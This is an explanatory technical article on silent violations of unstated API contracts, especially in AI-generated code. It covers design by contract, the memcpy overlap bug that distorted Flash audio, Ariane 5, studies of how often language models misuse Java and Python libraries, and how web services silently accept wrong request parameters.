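# Detecting silent violations of unstated API contracts in AI-generated code

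## What an API contract is and how a violation stays hidden

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, parameters or registers through which a program uses a library, a web service or a device. Almost every API has conditions for its use. For instance, a program has to open a file before reading from it, and a square-root function may require a non-negative number. These conditions, together with the results a caller can expect for meeting them, make up the API contract. Code that breaks a contract often fails at once, with a compiler error or a crash. But sometimes it compiles, passes its tests and runs for years, until an unusual input, a library update or a new processor causes it to produce a wrong result.

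Human programmers have always written such code, and coding agents now write it too. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's source files), edits code and runs commands to finish a software task. Much of its feedback comes from compilers and test suites, which don't alert it when it violates a condition that neither of them checks. The terms for describing this problem predate coding agents and come mostly from program verification, software testing and dependability engineering.

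The caller is the code that makes a call, and the callee is the function it calls. A precondition is a condition that must hold when the call is made; if it does not, the contract guarantees nothing about the result. A postcondition is what the contract guarantees if the precondition holds. A call-order rule restricts the order of several calls. For example, a program must open a file before reading it and must not read it after closing it. One can usually restate such a rule as a precondition on the state left by earlier calls ("the file is open"), but that state is often not visible where the programmer writes the next call. A violation, or API misuse, is a call or an order of calls that can break a condition of the contract.

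### Design by contract

The comparison with a contract comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) illustrates it with a Paris courier service. The client must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too big, too heavy or unpaid. In Eiffel, the programmer writes both parties' obligations into the function, the caller's as a precondition under the keyword `require` and the function's as a postcondition under `ensure`. In one of Meyer's examples, a function adds a child to a node in a tree. The caller must supply a child that exists, and the function must leave the node with one more child than before and make that node the new child's parent.

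Meyer's scheme also treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition as a bug in the callee. A condition belongs either in the `require` clause or in an `if` inside the routine, never in both. This rule went against defensive programming, the habit of checking everything everywhere, which Meyer thought only added code and more places for things to go wrong. The drawback is that the routine's body does nothing to handle a bad call, so the caller has to get it right.

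A contract is fair only if the caller can see its terms. Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who meets every listed condition is entitled to the result. Meyer did allow for terms outside the document, such as the laws and business customs that bind a courier without appearing on every receipt. Software has many unstated terms like these, and a caller can violate them without knowing they exist.

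Meyer credited the underlying ideas to Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, who had worked out ways of proving programs correct in the 1960s and 1970s. In notation based on Hoare's work, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. If P is false when S starts, nothing is guaranteed, and S may produce a wrong answer, crash or, by luck, do exactly what the caller wanted.

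### Where a condition can live

Most languages have nothing like Eiffel's `require` in everyday use, and conditions end up in one of four places.

| Where the condition lives | Example | What happens when a call breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| In a type or a schema (a machine-readable description of valid data) | A parameter accepts only whole numbers | The compiler or validator rejects the call |
| In a check inside the callee | A function tests whether a file is open | The program gets an error when the call runs |
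| In documentation only | Two areas of memory must not overlap | The call runs, and the result may or may not be right |
| Nowhere | A service works only if requests arrive one at a time, and its authors never noticed | The call runs, and no amount of reading would have helped |

A prose-only condition is one that appears in documentation but in no type, schema or check. A condition is "unstated" here if none of the compiler, the tests and the task description contains it, so a condition written in plain English in an international standard can still be unstated.

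### memcpy and the direction of copying

The C function `memcpy(dst, src, n)` is a case of this kind. It copies n bytes of memory from the address src to the address dst, on condition that the two areas do not overlap:

|dst − src| ≥ n

The C standard requires that the memory areas passed to `memcpy` not overlap. Jakub Jelinek's *Comment 305 for bug 727064* lists published sources for this condition, including the 1990 and 1999 C standards, several editions of the Unix standard POSIX, and the Linux manual page. If the areas overlap, the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined, so an implementation may do anything. The related function `memmove` does the same job without the condition.

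The postcondition is that each destination byte equals the corresponding source byte as it was before the call. If the two areas don't overlap, copying the bytes in any order satisfies the postcondition. The precondition exists so that a C library can use whichever order is fastest on a given processor.

Suppose a program holds the ten characters "0123456789" and calls `memcpy` to move eight of them, starting at offset 2, down to offset 0. The distance between source and destination is 2, which is less than 8, so the call violates the contract. The result depends on the direction of copying:

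```
before           0123456789
forward copy     2345678989
backward copy    8989898989
```

A forward copy reads each character before overwriting it, so the program gets the result the programmer intended. A backward copy starts at the end. It copies the 9 from offset 9 to offset 7, then the 8 from offset 8 to offset 6. Next it should copy the original 7 from offset 7, but that offset now holds a 9, so the 8 and 9 repeat through the whole string. The contract allows both outcomes because the caller broke it first. A programmer who tests the call on a forward-copying library will see the right answer every time.

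The table's rows are not cleanly separated. Since 1999, the C declaration of `memcpy`, quoted in a newsgroup discussion by Geoff (2014), has marked both pointers with the keyword `restrict`. The keyword represents a promise by the programmer that the pointers refer to separate memory. The standard does not require compilers to check this, so the condition appears in the type but the type does not enforce it.

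Even the written contract needs interpreting. The standard refers to copying between "objects that overlap", and in WG14's *Defect Report #042* (1992) a member of the C standards committee asked what counts as an object in that sentence. A 1993 BSD Unix manual, quoted by a commenter in Launchpad's *Comment 129 for bug 727064*, explicitly permitted overlap in that system's own `memcpy` but warned of "surprises" elsewhere. In *compiler generated overlapping memcpy diagnosed*, Pőcze quoted the documentation of GCC, a widely used C compiler, according to which copying from an address to itself should work, contrary to the standard. GCC generates such calls itself, and a checking tool that follows the standard reports them. Whether these reports are false alarms, meaning reports of a violation where the code keeps the contract, depends on which text one takes to be the contract.

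### The Flash plug-in

In the autumn of 2010, a user of Fedora, a Linux distribution, reported terrible sound from a music site that used Adobe's Flash plug-in (JCHuynh, 2010, *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*). The same plug-in had worked on the previous release, Fedora 13. For a month, people in the thread suspected sample-rate conversion, the sound driver's power saving, the sound server and the kernel. Then Michael Young tested successive versions of glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. The sound was good with version 2.12.90-3 and bad with 2.12.90-4, whose changelog listed a faster `memcpy` for several Intel processors. The new `memcpy` copied backward on those processors.

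Sitsofe Wheeler ran the plug-in under Valgrind, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory, and got a warning about a `memcpy` of 1,280 bytes between addresses 1,024 bytes apart, which meant the source and destination overlapped by 256 bytes. If that call copies strictly backward, the first 256 bytes of the result, a fifth of the block, repeat the last 256. Valgrind substitutes its own `memcpy`, and the distortion did not seem to occur in that run, but Valgrind still detected the violation.

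Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, had heard the distortion too, and described the fault as a bug "that normally would never show up". Copying forward is the natural way to write `memcpy`, and a forward copy to a lower address works even when the areas overlap. Most YouTube videos played normally, though one user noticed the distortion at the lowest quality setting. The 32-bit version of the plug-in was fine. glibc picked its `memcpy` according to the processor, so the same plug-in and library could behave differently on two machines.

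Developers then argued about who was responsible. Andreas Schwab, who maintained Fedora's glibc package, said the plug-in broke "well known rules that have existed forever". Torvalds replied that bugs happen, and that if `memcpy` gives no warning about overlap "there's no test coverage", so even well-designed software will contain them. He wrote that the kernel's policy is to keep programs working even when they depend on unintended side effects. Jelinek, however, said that glibc has to remain backward compatible only for correctly written programs. *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, a ticket submitted to Fedora's steering committee (FESCo), granted that the glibc developers were technically right about the plug-in but asked for a remedy anyway.

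Schwab was right by Meyer's rule that the bug was Adobe's, but Torvalds better explained why it had lasted so long. The eventual solution was a compromise. According to the Linux man-pages, the old copying order had "fortuitously hidden the bug", and glibc 2.14 gave programs linked against earlier versions a `memcpy` that tolerates overlap. Programs linked since then do not get that protection, so an overlapping `memcpy` written by a coding agent today may work, as Adobe's did before the update, until the copying order changes.

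### From fault to failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. In the Flash case, the fault was the overlapping call, the error was the wrong bytes in the sound buffer, and the failure was the noise. The fault was dormant before the glibc update, although the plug-in may have executed the call thousands of times a day.

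A violation is untriggered if no execution has yet turned it into a visible failure. A silent failure is a wrong result that arrives without an error message, exception or crash. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no output at all. They call a failure without a warning signal "unsignaled", and they point out that a detecting mechanism can itself fail, by missing a loss of function or by signalling one that never happened.

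Testing researchers break the same path into four steps, which Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, set out as reach, infect, propagate and reveal. A test exposes a fault only if it gets through all of them. With the ten-character string they look like this:

1. The test has to reach the faulty code. A test that never runs the copy has no chance.
2. The code has to infect the program's state, that is, make some stored value wrong. A forward copy leaves the state as the author intended, and the path ends here.
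3. The wrong state has to propagate to an output. The backward copy spoils only the first six characters, so a program that goes on to use the last four still delivers the right output.
4. The test has to look at the part of the output that is wrong. One that checks only the length of the string will pass on "8989898989".

Even professional testers often fail at the last step. Baral and Offutt report a preliminary study in which 93 tests triggered a fault and produced a wrong output, but 28 of them passed because their assertions didn't check the part that was wrong. Full-time software testers did worst, with 9 such passes in 17 tests, compared with 4 in 30 for undergraduates. The groups were small, so the ranking may not mean much.

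An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. It treats an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observations, and calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct. A test that passes on "8989898989" has an unsound oracle. Some oracles come from a formal specification, and others are derived from another source, such as an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the program's purpose because it rejects only behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the result.

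Silent failures get past implicit oracles by definition. JCHuynh caught this one by listening to the sound and comparing it with Fedora 13's. But a better output oracle would not catch a violation that stops at the second step. If the library copies forward, the overlapping call produces the right output, and even a perfect oracle would accept it. Valgrind found the violation because it compared the two addresses with the length of the copy, which amounts to testing the precondition.

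### Ariane 5

Reusing a module in a new setting can also trigger a dormant fault, even if neither its code nor its library has changed. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, known as Flight 501. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The value stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but exceeded it on Ariane 5 because the rocket had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight.

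The conversion raised an exception, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The error did produce a signal, a diagnostic bit pattern, but the main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position. The routine that performed the conversion served no purpose after lift-off.

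The engineers found seven variables whose conversion could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload under 80 percent, and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no reference to this reasoning in the source code. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the full flight simulations used software in place of the real units.

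Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, called the Ariane 5 crash a "reuse specification error". They wrote that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. If the limit had been written into the routine as a precondition, they argued, the people responsible for quality would have checked every call against it and "probably" avoided the crash.

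Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, argued against that claim step by step. The engineers thought an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed was also wrong. It took an integer as its input, although the fault occurred while the software was producing that integer, and it accepted any negative number. The supplier's reviewers could not have compared the limit with the trajectory, because the specification deliberately left the trajectory out. Checks during testing would not have helped either, because the tests did not put the real unit through the Ariane 5 flight. Garlington argued that an integrated system test would have exposed the fault without any contract in the code, and the Board also thought that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed it.

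Jézéquel later answered that the paper had been much less ambitious than Garlington took it to be. Garlington's account of what would have happened is more convincing, because a precondition is of little use to a reviewer who has no facts about the new caller. Writing range assumptions down is still good advice. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998), after weighing both papers, similarly classed the accident as a requirements error, which better requirements work and integrated testing should address, but held that explicit range assumptions are part of good practice and that a safety review should examine them.

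## How often AI-written code misuses libraries

In studies since 2023, well-known language models have broken a library's rules in about a third to more than two thirds of the programs they wrote. The rate depends heavily on which APIs a study covers, what the prompt mentions, and who or what decides that a call is wrong. In most of these studies, researchers checked the code with a tool or by eye and didn't run it, so the figures count violations whether or not they would produce a wrong result.

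### The first measurements

In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2024) tested several models on RobustAPI, their 2023 benchmark of 1,208 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each question is about one of 18 Java APIs. A checker parsed each answer, listed its calls and control structures in order, and compared the list with 41 usage rules. For example, a program must close a file after writing to it and check whether a file exists before creating it. GPT-4 broke at least one rule on 62 percent of the questions.

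That percentage includes answers that did not compile. Of the GPT-4 answers that did compile, 69 percent broke a rule. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, broke a rule in 50 percent of all its answers and 63 percent of those that compiled. Llama 2 broke a rule on fewer than 1 percent of the questions, but only 9 percent of its answers contained code that compiled. When the prompt included an unrelated worked example, 80 percent of its answers compiled, and 61 percent of those broke a rule.

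RobustAPI is a poor guide to Java code in general. Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose Stack Overflow answer contained a misuse, so the set consists of problems people had already got wrong. Some of its rules are also stricter than the API's contract. Java's `createNewFile` checks for an existing file and returns false if it finds one, so a program that skips the separate check breaks no precondition. At least 721 of the questions concern APIs whose misuse, by Zhong and Wang's classification, leads to a crash, which is not a silent failure, although the violation can stay untriggered for years.

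Misuse of a security API is usually silent. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, built pairs of programs that differ only in one cryptographic choice. In one pair, both programs turn a password into an encryption key, but the secure version uses 100,000 rounds of computation and the insecure one uses 100. A test that encrypts and then decrypts a message would pass with either. The difference matters only when an attacker tries to guess passwords, which takes much less computation at 100 rounds.

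In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT programming tasks involving Java security APIs. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026), which reused the tasks on newer models, reports that about 70 percent of ChatGPT's programs in the 2024 study contained a misuse, and that for some tasks all of them did.

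### Java security functions, measured again

The tasks cover 12 functions, such as symmetric encryption, digital signatures, password-based key derivation and checking a server's certificate, from two Java security libraries. Lu and colleagues used three wordings of each task and collected 30 programs per wording, which gives 1,080 programs for each combination of model and prompt. They tested two models, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 11 kinds of prompt, for a total of 23,760 programs.

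The basic prompt described the task without mentioning security. The researchers counted a program as valid if it used the required API and compiled, after small repairs such as adding a missing import. They checked the valid programs for 13 kinds of misuse, including constant keys, short keys, broken hash functions and missing hostname checks. The first author reviewed every valid program by hand and compared the results with those of CryptoGuard, a static misuse detector.

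If N is the number of programs generated, V the number of valid ones, and M the number of valid ones with at least one detected misuse, the study's three measures are:

```
validity            = V / N
conditional misuse  = M / V
joint yield         = (V − M) / N
```

With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 produced 1,019 valid programs out of 1,080, a validity of 94.4 percent. Of the valid programs, 373 contained a misuse, a conditional misuse of 36.6 percent. The other 646 were free of misuse, for a joint yield of 59.8 percent of all 1,080 programs. Llama produced 973 valid programs, 569 of them with a misuse, so its validity was 90.1 percent, its conditional misuse 58.5 percent and its joint yield 37.4 percent.

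Joint yield counts programs that compile, use the right API and contain none of the 13 misuses, so it is the figure closest to what a user wants. A model that rarely produces working code can have a low misuse count, as Llama 2 did in RobustAPI, but its joint yield will also be low.

Misuse rates varied widely between tasks. Neither model misused the API for asymmetric encryption or digital signatures. But every valid program Llama wrote for six of the 12 functions contained a misuse, and those six included symmetric encryption, key derivation and certificate validation. GPT-5.5 had the most trouble with key derivation, key storage and secure sockets. Lu and colleagues point out that these tasks involve several decisions that the task description leaves open, such as where the password comes from, how to choose the salt (a value mixed into the password) and how many rounds to run. The model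 has to get every one right, and the compiler gives no warning about any of them.

GPT-5.5's rate in everyday use would probably differ from 36.6 percent. The researchers ran it with reasoning switched off. Each program was also a single attempt at a self-contained class, and the model had no chance to compile, run and revise it. That feedback would probably raise validity, but it might do little to reduce misuse, since a program with a constant salt still compiles and runs normally.

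One person did all the manual review, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have agreed. Programs labeled "no detected misuse" had none of the 13 faults on the list, but they may have had others. Nobody tested what the programs did when they ran, so some of the "valid" ones may not work.

### What documentation and examples change

The other ten prompts added something to the task. One added a sentence or two telling the model to act as a senior engineer and always write secure, modern code. This lowered GPT-5.5's conditional misuse by 18.9 percentage points, but Llama's by only 5.2. A general reminder evidently helps a model that knows the specific rules but does not apply them unprompted, and helps less with a model that may not know them.

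Most of the remaining prompts used retrieval, in which a program searched 2,954 passages for those related to the task and added the five best matches to the prompt. Nearly all the passages came from API documentation and official developer guides, but 20 were complete code examples and 13 were short descriptions of misuse patterns. Three of the retrieval systems matched passages by meaning, using numerical representations of text, and cut conditional misuse by 29 to 33 points for Llama and 22 to 31 points for GPT-5.5. A fourth, which matched words, did about as well for GPT-5.5 but lowered Llama's conditional misuse by only 7.9 points.

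Lu and colleagues also limited one of the retrieval systems to one kind of material at a time. The table gives validity, conditional misuse and joint yield as percentages.

| Material added to the prompt | GPT-5.5: validity | misuse | yield | Llama-3.3-70B: validity | misuse | yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 36.6 | 59.8 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| API documentation | 98.2 | 23.1 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
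| Developer guides | 99.5 | 14.0 | 85.6 | 79.9 | 39.4 | 48.4 |
| Code examples | 100.0 | 10.5 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 21.4 | 76.7 |
| Misuse patterns | 94.1 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 29.5 | 60.0 |
| Passages from the whole collection | 100.0 | 14.2 | 85.8 | 97.3 | 27.8 | 70.3 |

API documentation, which is supposed to state the contract, helped least. Code examples helped both models more, perhaps because an example shows all the necessary choices together, while a reference page describes one class or method at a time. This ranking is uncertain because the study included only 12 functions, and most of the differences between one kind of material and the whole collection fall within its margin of error.

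GPT-5.5's zero in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the misuse patterns in its prompt came from the same work, by Mousavi and colleagues, as the criteria for scoring the programs. Each pattern named a fault, explained its consequence and gave a rule for avoiding it, so the prompt in effect told GPT-5.5 what its program would be checked for. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a relevant warning, which is useful where someone has already written one, but it gives no evidence about misuses that nobody has catalogued. Llama had the same warnings and still misused the API in 29.5 percent of its valid programs.

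Zhong and Wang also found that including one correct use of the same API in the prompt lowered the misuse rate among compilable answers from 69 to 54 percent for GPT-4 and from 63 to 39 percent for GPT-3.5. Writing out the usage rules in English did not lower GPT-3.5's rate, which was 65 percent with them. GPT-5.5's response to the misuse patterns suggests that newer models make better use of written rules, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different APIs and worded the rules differently.

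Another method is to alter the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing the prompt. *Many Repairs, One Direction* did this with five small open models and raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points.

### Loud errors and silent ones

Many library mistakes are loud, meaning that a compiler or the running program reports them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 Python files that Mistral and DeepSeek models had written for fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain. They found 228 import errors across 84 of the files. In 93 cases the model imported a real component from the wrong place, usually because the framework's developers had moved it. Another 79 errors were missing imports, and in 28 cases the model had made up the library or component. The rest were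 17 outdated imports and 11 unused ones.

The errors behind the 84 percent rate are much easier to deal with than those behind GPT-5.5's 36.6 percent. Python stops with an error when it cannot find an import, so an agent that runs the file will see the problem and can try again. A missing import goes unnoticed until the program reaches the line that needs it, so a test has to run that line. Up-to-date documentation helps here too. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that retrieves current documentation, compiles the code and sends errors back to the model. It reduced GPT-5's library errors over 300 tasks from 168 to 104. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system left 114 errors, compared with 177 without the documentation step and 132 without the compilation step. But the study judged correctness essentially by whether the code compiled and used its libraries properly on inspection, which would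 not reveal most silent failures.

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, proposed a classification that cuts across the two groups. They took 3,000 API calls each from Python and Java projects on GitHub and removed either the method name or the arguments. StarCoder-7B, an open model for code, and a GPT-4-based version of GitHub Copilot then filled the gaps. Where a completion differed from the developer's original, annotators assigned it to one of four types of misuse or judged it acceptable. The table breaks down Copilot's differing completions, with ranges covering the two languages.

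| Type | What the model did | Method names | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Chose an API that exists but does a different job | 22–25% | 4–6% |
| Hallucination | Made up a method or argument | 29–33% | 25–39% |
| Missing item | Left out something the call requires | 7.7–12.5% | 15–29% |
| Redundancy | Added an unnecessary call or argument | 7–12% | 7–12% |
| Acceptable | Differed from the developer, but reasonably | 24.5–27.3% | 28–35% |

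Hallucinations are the largest group, and most are easy to notice because a call to a nonexistent method fails at compile time or when the line runs. Intent misuse is the dangerous type for someone who relies on error messages. In one example, a function had to find the point farthest from a reference point. The model called NumPy's `abs`, which makes each number in an array positive, instead of computing the length of each vector. For the vector (3, −4), `abs` gives (3, 4), but the length is 5. The `abs` call is valid, so the program raises no error and continues with the wrong numbers.

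Copilot's completions differed from the developer's code in 35 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the language and on what Copilot had to fill in. Some of these differences were acceptable, so if the annotated sample is typical, roughly 25 to 35 percent of all completions were misuses. The paper reports totals of 3,892 method misuses and 2,560 argument misuses across both models, but its method counts for Java and Python add up to 3,932.

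This procedure compares the model's code with a human developer's rather than with the API's contract. If the hidden code had been Adobe's overlapping `memcpy`, a model that reproduced the call would have scored a perfect match, while the safe `memmove` would have gone to the annotators as a possible misuse. Zhuo and colleagues could not compile or run the projects, and they left out security problems and deprecated methods because these can't be judged reliably from a snippet. Their study therefore covers the choice of API well but provides little evidence about conditions stated only in prose.

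*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collected faults in real projects that developers blamed on AI tools, drawing on 230 bug-fixing commits, 453 exchanges with ChatGPT and 20 interviews. The faults included 36 cases where the model chose the wrong API and 32 where it passed the wrong parameters to the right one, compared with nearly 70 calls to functions or attributes that did not exist. In one conversation, the model wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect Caps Lock. The number 20 stands for Caps Lock in some systems, but in this library the call responded to the letter T.

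These counts cannot give a rate of misuse, because the researchers had no record of all the AI-written calls that worked. The counts are also biased towards noticeable errors. A developer had to notice each case and trace it to an AI tool, so a violation that has not yet caused trouble would rarely be included.

### Frameworks that rely on convention

A web framework's defaults and naming conventions impose many conditions that a programmer may never see in the code. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) had coding agents build the same web service from scratch in eight frameworks. The service had 19 operations, and a shared suite of 291 assertions tested its behaviour from outside. The study measured actual failures, unlike the studies based on reading code.

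The prompts ranged from naming only the framework to also prescribing a layered architecture, a database, and a library for translating between database rows and program objects. For the more capable combinations of model and agent software, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the least demanding prompts to the most demanding. This drop is the "constraint decay" of the paper's title. The prompts stated these requirements openly, so the drop shows that agents struggle to satisfy many conditions at once even when they are told what the conditions are.

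The comparison between frameworks is more relevant to unstated contracts. Across three models, agents passed 49.3 percent of the assertions with Flask, a small framework where the programmer spells most things out, but only 25.4 percent with Django and 24.2 percent with FastAPI. Dente and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit configuration. Django finds and connects parts of a program by convention, and FastAPI uses type annotations to determine how to validate a request. Implicit configuration can't be the whole explanation, however, because the lowest score, 18.5 percent, went to Hono, which is as explicit as the highest-scoring frameworks. The researchers suspect that models have seen few examples of the adapter Hono needs to run in this setting.

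Fastify, another of the eight, has a hidden condition: by default, it rejects certain requests with an empty body. That default accounted for half of the 20 logic errors by one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The model's application code was otherwise correct, but Fastify rejected the requests before the code could handle them.

Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, made 137 logic errors. About a quarter were database queries that ran without an error but returned the wrong data, and about a fifth were database calls that crashed. The benchmark caught both kinds because its assertions check the content of the responses.

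### Models newer than GPT-5.5

Published misuse rates seem to stop at GPT-5.5, whose tested version dates from April 2026. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports related results for later models, which had to adapt programs to new versions of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Its 73 tasks are based on 60 changes described in release notes, many of them silent. After one update, for instance, a program prints 3 where it used to print `Priority.HIGH`. After another, Python's `sum` returns a slightly more accurate result, which no longer matches the totals stored in a ledger.

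In the main part of the study, the models assembled their repairs from prepared fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and find all the wrong ones. A check on typical inputs accepted 41 percent of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note reduced this to 6.5 percent. Both figures are shares of all the possible wrong repairs, not of what models actually write.

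In a separate experiment, the models wrote complete programs. GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced few wrong ones. Of its wrong programs that ran cleanly, 71 percent passed the check on typical inputs, and 48 percent still passed with the extra input. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model, the extra input cut the share that passed from 52 to 11 percent. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes while simple checks miss a higher proportion of them, but GPT-5.6-luna produced too few wrong programs to be sure.

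*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on general programming tasks. All of them sometimes submitted faulty work after their own tests had passed. Some of those faults may be API misuse, but the study does not count API misuse separately. It is reasonable to expect lower misuse rates from these models than from GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off, but how much lower is unknown.

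### Comparison with human programmers

Human programmers misuse the same APIs. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) found at least one mistake in 88 percent of 11,748 Android apps that used cryptography. GPT-5.5's 36.6 percent might look like a large improvement by comparison.

But the two figures count different things. An app can contain many cryptographic calls, and it counts toward the 88 percent if even one is wrong. A program in the study by Lu and colleagues performs one task in one short class. If each call had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an app with 20 calls would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, chance of containing at least one mistake. Human programmers with a much lower error rate per call than GPT-5.5's could therefore have produced the Android result. The studies also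 used different rules and detection methods, and the apps are more than a decade older than the model.

Code examples in Stack Overflow answers are closer in size to the code models write for benchmarks. Zhong and Wang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues that found API misuse in 31 percent of these examples. GPT-4's rate on RobustAPI, 69 percent, is more than twice as high, but RobustAPI contains only questions whose human answers were faulty, so the human rate on the same questions is necessarily 100 percent. A fair comparison would give programmers and models the same tasks, chosen without regard to who had failed them before, and have the same judge grade the code without knowing who wrote it.

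## Web services that accept a wrong request without an error

The libraries in those studies run on the same machine as the program that calls them, so a programmer can usually inspect what they do. A web service runs on someone else's computer, and the caller sees only the response. Often the caller is the agent itself, which a developer has given a web API as a tool. The agent fills in the parameters to answer a user's question, with no compiler or test suite to check them. If the agent instead writes a program that calls the service, any wrong value it puts in the code is sent with every request.

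Most web APIs use HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. A client sends a request to an address, called an endpoint, with parameters such as `name=foo`. The response includes a status code, which is 200 for success and in the 400s for a faulty request. Providers commonly describe their endpoints in an OpenAPI document, which gives a schema for each parameter. The schema can require a whole number, set a maximum or list the permitted values (an enumeration, or `enum`). A program called a validator can then check requests against the schema and reject bad ones before they reach the service.

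A parameter can also have a description, which is a sentence for human readers that validators ignore. Here is a simplified version of a parameter from a real people-search service, first as published and then with its vocabulary in the schema:

```
department:
  type: string
  description: Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'.

department:
  type: string
  enum: [executive, hr, it, legal, marketing, ...]
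```

The first schema accepts `department=engineering` because it is a valid string. But the service has no department by that name, so it returns an empty list with status 200.

### A search for vice presidents

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how commercial web services respond to mistakes like this and what AI agents then tell their users. Its opening example uses a different people-search endpoint. The four calls below differ only in how they express two parameters.

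| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none given | 160,884 |

All four requests returned status 200 and no error. The service's term for a vice president is `vp`, and it expects the range from 51 to 200 employees to be written with a comma. Anyone who doesn't know this would conclude from the second result that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

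The third call returned exactly as many people as the call that specified no company size, which indicates that the server discarded the range. If the first count is right, more than four fifths of those 160,884 people work at companies of the wrong size. This is worse than an empty list because a careful user might be suspicious of an empty list but probably won't question a long list of real vice presidents.

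### Comparing several calls

Nobody can tell from the third response alone that anything went wrong. Metamorphic testing gets around this lack of an oracle by comparing several runs of a program. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output of any run, only how the outputs must be related. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers has a bug if min(a, b) and min(b, a) differ.

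In 2018, Segura, Parejo and colleagues applied this method to Spotify and YouTube in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*. They described six general patterns, including that sorting a search differently should return the same items and that adding a filter should return a subset of the original results. From these patterns they derived 60 specific relations by hand, and their tests found violations of 21. They reported 11 issues, 10 of which developers confirmed or other users reproduced. In one, a Spotify search for "banana boat" found 35 albums, but limiting it to albums playable in Spain raised the number to 45. In another, a YouTube search for "winter pentathlon 1949" returned 15 videos, but none when sorted by date.

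Those requests were valid and the services were at fault. Li and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study what services do with invalid requests. For each parameter, their probe makes three kinds of call:

- C, the base call, leaves the parameter out.
- A is the base call plus a valid value for the parameter.
- B is the base call plus an altered version of that value.

The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might plausibly make, such as using a synonym, a capital letter, a hyphen for an underscore, a number out of range or a slightly wrong parameter name. The probe reduces each response to a signature, written sig, which consists of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five. It then assigns B a verdict:

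```
B gets an error                honest error
sig(B) = sig(A)                normalised (handled correctly)
B is empty but A is not        silent empty
sig(B) = sig(C)                silent drop
anything else                  silent coercion
```

For company size in the example, A is the first call in the table, B is the third and C is the fourth. B matches C, so the verdict is a silent drop. The call with `vice_president` is a silent empty. A silent coercion would occur if, for example, the server read `51-200` as "at least 51" and returned a third set of people.

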